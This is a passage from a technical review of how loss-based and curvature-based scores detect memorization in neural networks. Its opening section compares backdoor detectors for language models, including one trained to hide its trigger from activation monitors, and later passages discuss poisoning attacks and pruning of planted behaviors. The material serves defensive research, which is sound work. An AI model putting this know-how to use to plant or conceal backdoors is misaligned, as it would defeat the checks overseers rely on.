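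On language models, they compared this method with four detectors that look for unusual internal activations. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model and trigger | Best activation-based detector | Trace correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed phrase, after 1,024 training examples | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed phrase, after 4,096 training examples | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed phrase, after 4,096 training examples | 0.976 | 0.992 |
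| Gemma 2 2B, user's biography describes a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, trained to hide the trigger from activation-based detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues rated each defense by how much it reduced the attack's success and how much accuracy it lost on clean images. A perfect defense scores 1, and doing nothing scores 0.5. Averaged over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, their best method for checking inputs one at a time scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defense. They gave each detection method the threshold that maximized its rating, which a real user could not do without knowing which inputs contained the trigger. When only 0.1% of the training data contained the trigger, the advantage was small (0.63 against 0.59). On a standard benchmark for detecting unfamiliar images, the one-at-a-time method was competitive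 but did not beat the best existing detectors.

These results partly support the fragility hypothesis. Keenan and colleagues found that triggered inputs tend to have higher average losses over the draws and larger loss variances, so both sampled scores should tend to be higher for them. In a small network, 90% of the squared gradient length for clean inputs lay along the 208 steepest directions of the clean-data loss, while triggered inputs needed 1,605 directions to reach the same share. The backdoor thus relied more on directions that clean data leave flat, as the isolation explanation predicts, and this may explain the higher losses and variances. However, they do not report how well the mean or variance alone would detect triggers. They prefer correlation because it removes differences in variance.

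Keenan and colleagues also don't include a gradient baseline, and their settings suggest that one might do well. For Gemma they used γ = 50,000 and nβ = 10, so the loss outweighs the pull only in directions where its average curvature exceeds 5,000. In the quadratic approximation, a strong pull makes the correlation between two traces approach the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which takes one backward pass per input to compute instead of 1,000 draws. In a sweep on one image backdoor, detection stayed strong for γ above 1,000 and up to 100,000, so it did not seem to depend on flatness weighting. A gradient baseline would also be worth trying because their method takes about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma, against about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors.

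*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to detect backdoors. These decompose a model's activations into more interpretable features. The best single feature reached AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.87 on four language models. These scores are lower than those from Keenan and colleagues, but the models and backdoors were different.

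The research group EleutherAI worked with "quirky" models, which answer accurately when a prompt begins with "Alice:" and follow an unreliable rule when it begins with "Bob:". Its *MAD research update* reported an average AUROC of 0.95 for telling the two cases apart. *MAD research update 2* found much worse detection on tasks other than arithmetic when Llama 3.1 8B replaced Mistral 7B, and called the results discouraging. A high AUROC on one model may therefore not carry over to another.

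Keenan and colleagues tested the language models on 313 clean and 313 triggered prompts. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on the clean prompts, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. If triggers were rare, appearing in one prompt in 10,000, that rate would produce about 100 false alarms for every triggered prompt. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation-based detector that needs little compute, then running the slower method only on the inputs it flags.

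A backdoor also differs from a memorized text because a model that gives the same hostile reply to any prompt containing a certain phrase has learned a rule that covers many prompts, even though ordinary prompts never use it. Keenan and colleagues also separated the two personas perfectly in an arithmetic version of the quirky models, in which Bob always adds one to the first digit of the sum, so he believes 12 + 14 is 36. The model can apply that rule to sums it has never seen, and Bob's prompts still stood out as anomalous in the traces.

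## Separating isolated recall from shared mechanisms

A score for one example cannot show which other examples the model handles in the same way. Suppose a model has two parameters, u and v, and four examples have losses u², u², v² and v². With β = 1 and no pull, all four have a mean score of 1/4 and a variance score of 1/8, so neither score shows that the first example belongs with the second. The loss traces show this because the first two losses rise and fall together from draw to draw, independently of the other two.

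### The loss kernel

Adam and colleagues collect these comparisons in the loss kernel, the matrix whose diagonal entries are the variance scores. Its entry for examples i and j is the covariance of their losses over the draws:

K(i, j) = average of ℓᵢ(w)ℓⱼ(w) − ( average of ℓᵢ(w) ) · ( average of ℓⱼ(w) ).

Dividing K(i, j) by the square root of K(i, i) · K(j, j) gives the correlation R(i, j), which lies between −1 and 1. In the four-example model, R is 1 for two examples that share a parameter and 0 for two that don't.

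The kernel can also compare a training example with inputs that the network has never seen, which suggests a test for memorization. If an example has a high score because it needs a rare skill, the perturbations that raise its loss should also raise the loss on new inputs that need that skill. If the network memorized the example, the loss on new inputs should not closely track the example's loss under perturbation, unless those inputs are near copies of it.

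Adam and colleagues prove that K is zero between two tasks that use separate parameters. The proof has five steps.

1. Split the parameters into two sets, w_A and w_B. Assume that the loss on every example of task A depends only on w_A, and the loss on every example of task B only on w_B.
2. The total training loss is then a sum, L_A(w_A) + L_B(w_B).
3. The pull toward w₀ splits in the same way, because the squared distance from w₀ is the squared distance in w_A plus the squared distance in w_B.
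4. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the density of the localized posterior is a function of w_A times a function of w_B. This makes w_A and w_B statistically independent.
5. A loss from task A and a loss from task B are therefore independent too, and their covariance is zero.

Adam and colleagues doubt that real networks meet the assumption in the first step, because the same weights often take part in several unrelated computations, and mechanisms may separate only after a change of coordinates. If that change is a rotation, the covariance is still zero, because a rotation leaves the pull unchanged. For example, the losses (u+v)² and (u−v)² both depend on both parameters, but a rotation separates them. When the directions are not at right angles, a strong pull can make two separate mechanisms look related. The losses u² and (u+v)² can move independently, but their correlation rises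 from 0 without the pull to 0.08 when β and γ are both 1, and to close to 0.5 when the pull dominates.

The converse of the theorem is false. In the earlier model that estimates the average of 10,000 measurements, every loss depends on the same parameter. But at β = 1, the losses for measurements with residuals 0 and 1 have a correlation of only 0.007, because the first loss rises whichever way the parameter moves, while whether the second rises or falls mostly depends on the direction. The losses for measurements with residuals 1 and −1 have a correlation close to −1. So a correlation near zero doesn't prove that two examples use separate mechanisms, and a strongly negative one can mean that changing a shared parameter lowers one loss and raises the other.

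### Tests on arithmetic

Adam and colleagues tested the theorem's prediction on the two-layer transformer that does addition and division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. They gave each operation its own set of tokens, trained the model to perfect accuracy, and computed the kernel for 10,000 problems, half from each task. Covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero, while those within a task were much larger. On a map that places correlated problems close together, the two tasks formed separate clusters. A third, small cluster contained the problems that divide zero by another number, where the answer is always zero, although nobody had labeled these as a special case.

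The result agrees with the theorem, but Adam and colleagues don't know whether the model uses separate weights for the two tasks. Each task also has its own tokens, and its own weights for representing them, which guarantees some separation. The kernel of an untrained copy would show how much of the result comes from the tokens alone.

*Interpreting Complexity* describes an earlier experiment without separate number tokens. The transformer learned addition modulo 10 and multiplication modulo 29, and punctuation indicated which operation to perform. Multiplication by zero had the lowest mean score, and double-digit multiplication by far the highest. Problems with zero as a factor also formed their own clusters, split by whether the other number had one digit or two, and then by which number was zero. The author suggests that the network has a quick check for zeros that bypasses ordinary multiplication.

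This explanation is plausible, and the small cluster in the later experiment is consistent with it. But zero is the answer to 57 of the 841 multiplication problems, while each other answer is correct for only 28. The mean score divides a parameter's contribution among the examples that depend on it, so the low score may partly reflect how common zero is as an answer.

The clusters changed with temperature, but the essay is inconsistent about how. In one passage, addition split into subclusters at low temperature and multiplication at high temperature, while a later passage has the reverse. At both temperatures, single-digit multiplications with answers below 10 landed among the addition problems. The author takes this as a sign that the two tasks share some circuitry. But the addition problems also have answers below 10, so the two groups share answer tokens, and the output-layer artifact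 alone could have produced the grouping.

### Photographs and the WordNet hierarchy

For photographs, nobody knows in advance which images share a mechanism. Adam and colleagues therefore compared the kernel of Inception-v1 with WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings from which ImageNet takes its 1,000 classes. In WordNet, for example, a terrier is a dog and a dog is an animal. For each of 10,000 validation images, they found the 30 most correlated images from other classes. At each level of the hierarchy, they then divided the chance that an image and one of these neighbors shared a category by the chance that a random pair did.

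Neighbors shared categories more often than random pairs did, especially at intermediate levels of the hierarchy and for images from very specific classes. On the map, animals separated from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between. These divisions appeared gradually during training, with a rough split between living and nonliving things visible by step 710 and a cluster of dogs by step 1,388. The most correlated images also often shared a texture, shape or layout. For example, an image of a fluffy coat was correlated with images of fluffy animals. The network may therefore be reusing visual features that happen to follow the hierarchy.

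The output-layer artifact probably does not explain the alignment, because noise in the output layer tends to move the losses on related classes in opposite directions. If a perturbation raises the network's output for "beagle", the loss falls on a picture of a beagle and rises on a picture of a basset hound that the network partly mistakes for a beagle.

However, sampling may not have been necessary. The alignment was better under a stronger pull, where a map made from gradients alone might look much the same.

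In the kernel, mislabeled images also formed a distinct cluster for both MNIST and Inception-v1. This complicates the isolation explanation for memorized labels, because if a network stored each wrong label in its own parameters, the losses on these images would be uncorrelated and the images would not cluster. Perhaps the network has to override the same general mechanism for all of them, namely the features that support the correct labels. A draw that strengthens those features would then raise the loss on many mislabeled images at once.

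### Memorized examples are sharp in different directions

Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire looked for shared mechanisms in the weights instead of comparing pairs of examples. They started from an apparent contradiction. Earlier studies had found that the loss on a memorized example is sharply curved, but when Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over many examples, memorization was associated with the flat directions.

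If each memorized example is sharp in its own direction, its loss can curve steeply along that direction while the average loss stays nearly flat. Suppose the loss on each of 10,000 examples has curvature 1 along a shared direction, and the loss on one memorized example also has curvature 100 along a direction that affects no other example. In the average loss, the shared direction still has curvature 1, but the memorized example's direction has curvature of only 0.01 because the average is taken over 10,000 examples.

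Bernstein and colleagues tested how separate these directions are in small image classifiers. They took one memorized image, found the nine directions in the weights to which the network's output for that image was most sensitive, and deleted them. When the image was a mislabeled photograph, the network still gave 99.8% of the mislabeled photographs their memorized labels. When it was random noise, accuracy on the memorized noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%. So the mislabeled photographs depended on largely separate directions, but the noise images shared some of theirs.

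### Finding the shared directions with K-FAC

To separate shared directions from isolated ones, Merullo and colleagues needed the curvature of the average loss in every direction of a large weight matrix W. They estimated it with K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which approximates the Fisher information.

For one token, let a be the vector of activations that enters W, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that leaves it. The gradient with respect to W is the outer product gaᵀ. The part of the Fisher information that belongs to W is therefore the average of (ggᵀ) ⊗ (aaᵀ), where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. K-FAC averages the two factors separately:

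F_W ≈ G ⊗ A, where G = average of ggᵀ and A = average of aaᵀ.

This approximation would be exact if the activations and the gradients were statistically independent. For a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix, the exact Fisher block has 1 trillion entries, whereas G and A have 2 million in total. The gradients use tokens sampled from the model's predictions, as the Fisher information requires.

The eigenvectors also factor. If G has eigenvectors uᵢ with eigenvalues sᵢ, and A has eigenvectors vⱼ with eigenvalues tⱼ, then each outer product uᵢvⱼᵀ is a component of the same shape as W, with curvature sᵢtⱼ. The edit removes the components with the least curvature:

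1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of training text and compute G and A for each matrix to be edited.
2. Compute the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of G and A.
3. Rewrite W in terms of the components. The coefficient of uᵢvⱼᵀ is uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
4. Rank the components by sᵢtⱼ and keep the highest until their curvatures add up to 60% of the total.
5. Set all the other coefficients to zero and convert the result back into an ordinary weight matrix.

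For example, if G has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and A has eigenvalues 3 and 1, the four components have curvatures 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first already accounts for 60% of the total of 20, so the edit keeps it and deletes the other three.

Merullo and colleagues edited two of the feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23 to 25 of the language model OLMo-2 7B. They used known memorized passages to choose the layers and the 60% threshold, so the procedure still needed some examples of memorization.

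### What the edited model could still do

The table shows how much of its original accuracy the model kept.

| Type of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The most informative comparison comes from testing the edited model on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with and without the relevant article in the prompt. The model kept 95% of its original accuracy with the article and 83% when it had to answer from memory. The edit therefore damaged the model's stored facts more than its ability to read and answer questions.

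The edit also damaged recitation of text that was not used to choose the settings. Before the edit, the model completed almost all of a set of famous historical quotations word for word, and afterward it completed 16%. BalancedSubnet, a method that is given a list of passages to forget and learns which weights to remove, left 60% of these quotations intact.

Merullo and colleagues also tried deleting the weakest singular directions of the weight matrices, which requires no data. This suppressed memorized text about as well as the K-FAC edit, so the results do not show that curvature is the best guide to memorization. The model recited 3.0% of the memorized training passages and 17.5% of the quotations, compared with 3.4% and 16.1% after the K-FAC edit. The side effects on ordinary text were similar. K-FAC had a clearer advantage in the image model with random labels. Both edits cut reproduction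 of those labels from about 82% to 3.5%, but the model correctly labeled 66.5% of the affected images after the K-FAC edit and 58.9% after the other.

The edit also raised the average loss on ordinary text by about 0.18 per token. In *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language summary of the work, Goodfire calls the method immature and warns that it can remove too much while still missing some memorized text.

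The edit reduced accuracy more on rare facts than on common ones. Accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities barely changed. (The frequency ranking is approximate because it comes from an earlier model with different training data.) The isolation explanation predicts this pattern, since fewer passages depend on the weights that store a rare fact. These losses also mean that the edit removes knowledge the model can express in many wordings, which is different from reciting a passage.

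### Layers and data

Bernstein and colleagues checked the approach on small networks, where they could compute the exact Fisher information for each layer. In an image classifier trained on ordinary images and 500 random-noise images, keeping only the top 45 directions of the first layer preserved nearly all the accuracy on ordinary images but reduced accuracy on the noise images to below 30%. In the last layer, the approach could not separate the two kinds of image at all.

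Mislabeled photographs were harder to separate than noise images. Bernstein and colleagues got a clear separation across the whole network only when they computed the Fisher information from correctly labeled images. With mislabeled images included, they found only some separation within individual layers. This limits the method's use for finding wrong labels, because it works best when those labels have already been removed. In the first layer, ordinary images contributed most to the top directions and noise images to the bottom ones, but mislabeled and correctly labeled photographs contributed in a constant ratio across all directions. A mislabeled photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the network presumably processes it with many of the same features as a correctly labeled one.

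Bernstein and colleagues also trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. The transformers first learned to do this for new rules, then got worse at it as they memorized the rules in their training data. Deleting low-curvature directions from a feed-forward layer recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules. Deleting them from an attention layer only reduced performance.

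### Is arithmetic memorized?

The losses in mathematics came largely from calculation errors. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy on a test of multistep arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, while its accuracy on true-or-false logic expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

Merullo and colleagues could not tell whether the model had memorized its sums or was calculating them. They caution that low curvature could reflect sophisticated structure rather than memorization.

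Later work makes calculation a more credible explanation. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that represents numbers as positions on circles. The model also uses it to work out what month is six months after August. A summary from IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics, describes a study that gave language models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models' internal representations of numbers repeated with periods such as 2 and 10, which track whether a number is even and its last digit. These findings concern other models, so they don't settle what OLMo-2 does.

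Average curvature cannot distinguish the two explanations because it depends on how often a direction matters in the text, not on how many different problems the direction helps solve. If a direction has curvature 1 for one token in 10,000 and 0 for the rest, its average curvature is 0.0001, whether the tokens with curvature 1 all come from copies of one memorized passage or from thousands of different sums.

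The loss kernel could help distinguish a model that stores each answer separately from one that has a general addition mechanism. Losses on different sums should vary mostly independently if the answers are stored separately, but rise together if the model uses a general mechanism, even for sums absent from the training data. The test would have to compare sums with different answer tokens to avoid the output-layer artifact. Recomputing K-FAC on text full of arithmetic would not be enough, because the curvature of the relevant directions should rise under either explanation.

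### Susceptibilities

A related measurement, susceptibility, links individual tokens to parts of the network. For a component such as an attention head, let φ be the rise in the average loss when only that component's weights move. The component's susceptibility to a token is minus the covariance, over the draws, between φ and the difference between that token's loss and the average loss. Up to a constant factor, this is the rate at which the expected value of φ would change if the data contained slightly more of that token in that context. Each token has one susceptibility per component, and tokens that the model predicts for similar reasons should have similar lists of susceptibilities. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed these lists for 780,000 tokens in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model and found 510 interpretable clusters, such as sentence openings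 and variable names in mathematics. About half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a larger Pythia model.

Susceptibilities also allow a causal test, because they predict how a change in the training data will affect a component. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) tested this on the induction circuit, which lets a language model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt. The circuit formed earlier in training when the tokens that susceptibilities linked to it were given more weight, and it formed later or not at all when they were given less.

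## What a high or low score can mean

When a training set is ranked by score, memorized examples are expected to be at the top, but other kinds of examples can also rank high, and some memorized content can rank near the bottom. Follow-up tests, run in order of increasing compute, can separate most of these cases.

### High scores without memorization

A network can't have memorized a label or passage that it doesn't reproduce, but a poorly fitted example can still have a high variance score because its gradient is usually large. The quickest check is to run one forward pass and see whether the network gets the example right. This identifies most of these cases, and retraining without the example can settle borderline ones.

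A long passage can rank high because its score adds up the losses of many tokens. An average rise of 0.02 per token adds 1 to the total for a 50-token passage and 10 for a 500-token one. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects the mean score. The variance score is harder to correct because the variance of the total grows in proportion to length if the token losses vary independently, but with the square of length if they move together. Comparing windows of equal length avoids this problem. It also keeps a short recited stretch from being averaged out over a long document.

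An ambiguous input, such as a digit that could be a 4 or a 9, leaves the network almost evenly split between answers, so its loss can respond strongly to small parameter changes. Paraphrasing a text or slightly shifting an image can reveal this ambiguity. If the answer switches between the same two candidates, the input is probably ambiguous. If the network confidently gives the recorded answer to the original but a different answer to every paraphrase, memorization is more likely. Paraphrasing alone usually has little effect on performance. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how language models respond to altered prompts, found that machine-written paraphrases lowered performance less than changing individual words or adding context.

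If an example has a wrong label, the network may well have memorized it. A person who relabels the input without seeing the recorded label can show that the label is wrong, but not how the network learned it.

For a rare but valid example, the loss kernel can be used to compare it with near neighbors, such as new photographs of the same unusual bird. If the network gets the neighbors right and their losses rise in the same draws as the example's loss, the high score reflects a rare skill, though the network may have learned it by memorizing the example. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) describes another test, which continues training on a second set of data and records how soon the network forgets each example from the first. This can help distinguish rare, mislabeled and complex examples.

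A precise computation may also be easy to disrupt, which could explain why the edit by Merullo and colleagues damaged arithmetic along with recitation. Held-out cases of the same rule can help distinguish calculation from memorization. If the sum 4,817 + 2,956 has a high score, one can test the model on a few hundred other four-digit sums that do not occur in the training data. The model should get most of them right if it calculates and almost none if it only stores answers.

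Retraining without the example is the most direct test of memorization, but it takes many runs. With ten runs that include the example and ten that leave it out, the standard error of the difference in accuracy can be as large as 0.22. Reducing it to 0.1 can take 50 runs of each kind. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), which studies image models in scientific fields, saves compute by removing only the hardest 5% of training examples. Someone with a ranked list could likewise remove only the examples at the top. However, removing two similar examples together can make both look memorized, even if the network could have learned either one from the other.

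Retraining can also give misleading results for text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers removed memorized sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete some of the removed sequences word for word. When they repeated the training five times, the number of sequences completed was fairly stable, but the overlap between runs was not very high. A single retrained model is therefore weak evidence about any one passage.

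### Low scores on memorized content

In the earlier set of 1,000 examples, the memorized one had a mean score of 0.25 at β = γ = 1. Now suppose that it occurs k times. The summed loss has curvature k along direction B, so the draws have variance 1/(k + γ) along it, and each copy has mean score

1 / ( 2(k + γ) ).

| Copies | Mean score per copy, γ = 1 | Mean score per copy, γ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
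| 1 | 0.25 | 0.00050 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.00050 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.00045 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.00025 |

At γ = 1, each of 100 copies of a text scores a fiftieth of what a single copy would. With 1,000 copies, the text scores about the same as an ordinary example, so heavily duplicated text can look robust even if the network reproduces it perfectly. The variance score falls faster, from 0.125 for a single copy to 0.00005 for each of 100 copies.

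The quadratic model predicts this, assuming that the loss is strong enough relative to the pull to affect the draws. At γ = 1,000, going from one copy to 100 lowers the mean score by only 9%. With the published Inception-v1 settings, the pull is far stronger relative to the loss, so even 1,000 copies of an image would probably have little effect on the draws, though the copies may still change what the network learns.

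Adding up the loss traces of all the copies undoes the dilution. For 100 copies at γ = 1, the summed trace has a mean score of 0.495. But the summed trace of the 999 ordinary examples also has a mean score of about 0.5. The scores alone are therefore not enough to distinguish 100 copies of one text from 100 different problems that the network solves with one rule. One also has to count how many of the inputs are different.

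Redundant storage can also lower a score. Suppose a network stores a passage in two places and can recite it from either one, so that the loss is u²v² for parameters u and v. If the draws give each parameter a variance of 0.01, the loss rises by 0.0001 on average, compared with 0.01 if the passage depended on u alone. A very confident prediction can also have a low score if the draws are too small to reduce that confidence much.

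Sometimes a low score on recited text is correct because the network never memorized the text. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, found high verbatim recall for tables, recipe lists and contents pages, and attributed this recall to learned templates. These passages typically had a type–token ratio (distinct tokens divided by total tokens) of 0.4 or less over 500 tokens. Checking this ratio takes almost no compute.

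### Evidence on duplicated text

Dilution would matter in practice because language models memorize duplicated text more often. Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, tested GPT-Neo models on 1,000 sequences and found that verbatim memorization rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies. Among sequences with fewer than ten copies, the models memorized complex text less often than simple text, but complexity made almost no difference at 100 copies or more. The quadratic model therefore predicts the lowest scores for the texts that a language model is most likely to reproduce verbatim.

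Experiments on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, partly support this prediction. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small language models on 10,000 invented biographies and showed some of them ten times as often as the others, in varied wording. They then raised the loss on questions about one attribute, such as a person's employer. In the smallest model, question-answering scores fell below 20% for both frequent and infrequent biographies, but its scores for completing the biographies stayed about 20 points higher for the frequent ones. Rare facts also disappeared faster from the language model OLMo-7B. However, unlearning moves the parameters in a direction chosen to raise the loss, whereas a sampled score averages over random movements.

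Evidence on verbatim recall points the other way. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied sequences that Pythia-1B had memorized, half with more than five copies in the training data and half with five or fewer. They added control sequences with similar numbers of copies, making four groups of 32. For each sequence, they measured the length of the average loss gradient along a simulated training step. This measure of sensitivity was highest for memorized sequences with many copies. Updates from other training data also tended to undo the model's memory of these sequences, so the model needed repeated copies to restore it. For memorized sequences with few copies, updates from other data had little effect on average.

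These findings challenge the model's assumption that memorized text has its own direction. The assumption seems more accurate for rare memorized text, while duplicated text appears to compete with other data for the same parameters. When the pull is strong, the variance score follows the squared gradient norm, so duplicated text might rank high instead of low. Computing sampled scores for both groups would settle this, but nobody appears to have done it.

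Eichin and colleagues also used their measurements to predict which of the 128 sequences the final model would memorize. At step 10,000, predictions from the loss alone were 84.4% accurate, and adding sensitivity and the other measurements raised accuracy to 90.6%. The difference is about eight sequences, but it suggests that sensitivity provides some information beyond the loss.

A planted behavior may be stable for the same reason as duplicated text. If 100 training examples teach a model to respond to one trigger, they share a mechanism, and each example gets only a small part of that mechanism's score. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that an attack's success depends on the absolute number of planted examples, not their proportion of the data. Successful attacks may therefore involve enough examples for this dilution to matter.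 Keenan and colleagues, however, found higher losses and variances for triggered inputs, but they used a pull strong enough to prevent most of the dilution.

Pruning experiments give mixed results on how fragile planted behaviors are. *ToxScreen* (2026) removed attention heads or feed-forward layers from models with planted behaviors. At 50% sparsity, the success rate of a planted sentiment behavior fell from 46% to about 26%, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 58% to about 44%. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so accuracy above chance fell by a little over 40%, about the same proportion as the sentiment behavior's success rate. A behavior that suppressed refusals was more fragile. Its success rate fell from about 21% to between 7% and 10%, with a similar loss of accuracy. Pruning this severe damages the whole model, so it does not test whether a behavior survives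 weight changes that keep the loss low.

Tests on planted items may also make a score look better than it is. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that unlearning removed fine-tuned knowledge much faster than pretrained knowledge in models that handle both images and text. A score that detects triggers planted by fine-tuning might therefore miss passages the model memorized during pretraining.

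### Rescaling the weights

Because the pull applies equally to all coordinates, rescaling a unit's weights can change a score without changing the network's function. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) illustrates the problem with the network c · ReLU(ax), where a, c and x are positive.

Their network shows how large the effect on a mean score can be. Suppose that only one example uses this unit, that its input is x = 1, and that the network fits it exactly. With loss ½(y − cax)², the curvature is a² + c² in one direction and zero in the other. The quadratic formula then gives

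m = (β/2) · (a² + c²) / ( β(a² + c²) + γ ).

At β = 1 and γ = 1,000, the mean score is 0.001 for a = c = 1 and 0.045 for a = 10 and c = 0.1, about 46 times as high, even though the function is the same. At γ = 1, the two scores are 0.33 and 0.50, so a stronger pull (higher γ) makes the problem worse. Because different examples depend on different units, rescaling can change their ranking.

Adam and colleagues cite this rescaling symmetry as a reason to distrust methods based on the size of weights or gradients, but their own sampling distribution pulls equally on every coordinate, so rescaling can affect their method too. Lau and colleagues tested a whole-model estimate on networks rescaled by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed constant. But they had to adjust the sampler by hand using the known rescaling factor, which nobody has for an ordinary network.

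Pal and Rai propose a more general fix for the Laplace approximation, whose covariance has the same form as S. Before computing it, they rescale each hidden unit to a standard balance between its incoming and outgoing weights. All rescaled versions of a network then become the same network, so their sampled scores would agree too. But the choice of balance is a convention, and another choice could give a different ranking. Transformers need more than this rescaling, since *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that they have richer symmetries than rescaling alone.

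A researcher can check a ranking by rescaling the network's ReLU units and scoring the examples again. Each unit's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by a random factor between 1/2 and 2, and its outgoing weights are divided by the same factor. If the top of the list changes much, and smaller sampling steps don't restore the original order, the ranking depends on arbitrary features of the parameters.

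### Other kinds of instability

Sampled scores measure instability under parameter changes. An example can be stable in that sense but unstable when someone rewords the prompt, retrains the network or rounds its weights.

Rewording a prompt changes the model's input but not its parameters. In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) inserted, deleted, replaced and shuffled tokens in prompts for Pythia models. The overlap between the output and the training text fell by 0.6 for memorized sequences but only 0.01 for others. Part of this gap arises because sequences counted as memorized only if their overlap exceeded 0.5, so the others had less room to fall. Still, a license notice with a thousand copies could have a low sampled score and become unrecoverable after a small change to the prompt.

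Instability under retraining refers to differences between separately trained networks. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen trained five language models with different random seeds and data orders. For each of a million tokens of unseen text, they measured how much the loss fluctuated late in training within one run and how much the learning curve differed between runs. More frequent tokens were more stable on both measures. However, the late fluctuations come from ordinary training updates, so they are not the same as sensitivity to random draws.

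Quantization rounds the weights so that they take less memory. If the allowed values are a distance q apart and the rounding errors are independent and uniform, each error has variance q²/12. To second order, the expected rise in example i's loss is (q²/24) tr Hᵢ. This makes the Hessian trace a more natural predictor of quantization damage than a flatness-weighted score, because rounding also disturbs directions that the rest of the data constrain.

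Exact recitation can be sensitive to even smaller numerical changes. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10–20% of the sequences that an earlier study had recorded as memorized. Only a small fraction of the tokens differed, and the researchers think small numerical differences in hardware and software are the likely cause.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare sampled scores with sensitivity to rewording on the same items, but Krishnan and colleagues tested the same facts in two formats after changing the models' parameters. Models that could no longer answer questions about a biography could often still complete it, and this gap grew with model size. How robust a fact seems can therefore depend on the format used to test it.

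Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, measured two other kinds of robustness in 20 models from six families. They added noise to the first layer's activations, and they looked for the shortest prompt that still produced a memorized sequence. Later layers removed some of the noise, but less well for memorized sequences than for others. Among the OLMo models, the more capable ones withstood noise better but did not necessarily recall text from shorter prompts, so the two kinds of robustness can differ, at least between models. Chen and colleagues did not perturb the weights, so their results don't show how either kind relates to a sampled score.

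### From correlation to cause

The scores are correlational evidence of memorization. A high score does not identify which parameters are responsible or show that they are used only for that example. Retraining can show that an example's presence in the data caused the behavior, but not where the network stores the example.

Supporting a causal claim about storage would require a targeted ablation. A researcher would use the draws to find the parameter directions that best predict the rise in the example's loss, then remove those directions from the trained network. If the network stores the example in isolated parameters, it should then fail on the example but still handle near neighbors, held-out cases of the same rule and other memorized examples. Removing equally large random directions should not have the same effect.

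In a related ablation, Eichin and colleagues ranked parameters by how much they had helped lower the loss on memorized sequences, then set the top ones to zero. Zeroing about 0.002% of Pythia-1B's parameters stopped exact recitation of the sampled sequences, while the loss on control text changed by less than 0.1. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head could do the same. This is causal evidence that those parameters support recitation, but the models stopped reciting many sequences at once, which suggests that the sequences share a mechanism. To show that a passage has its own parameters, an ablation would have to stop recitation of that passage alone.
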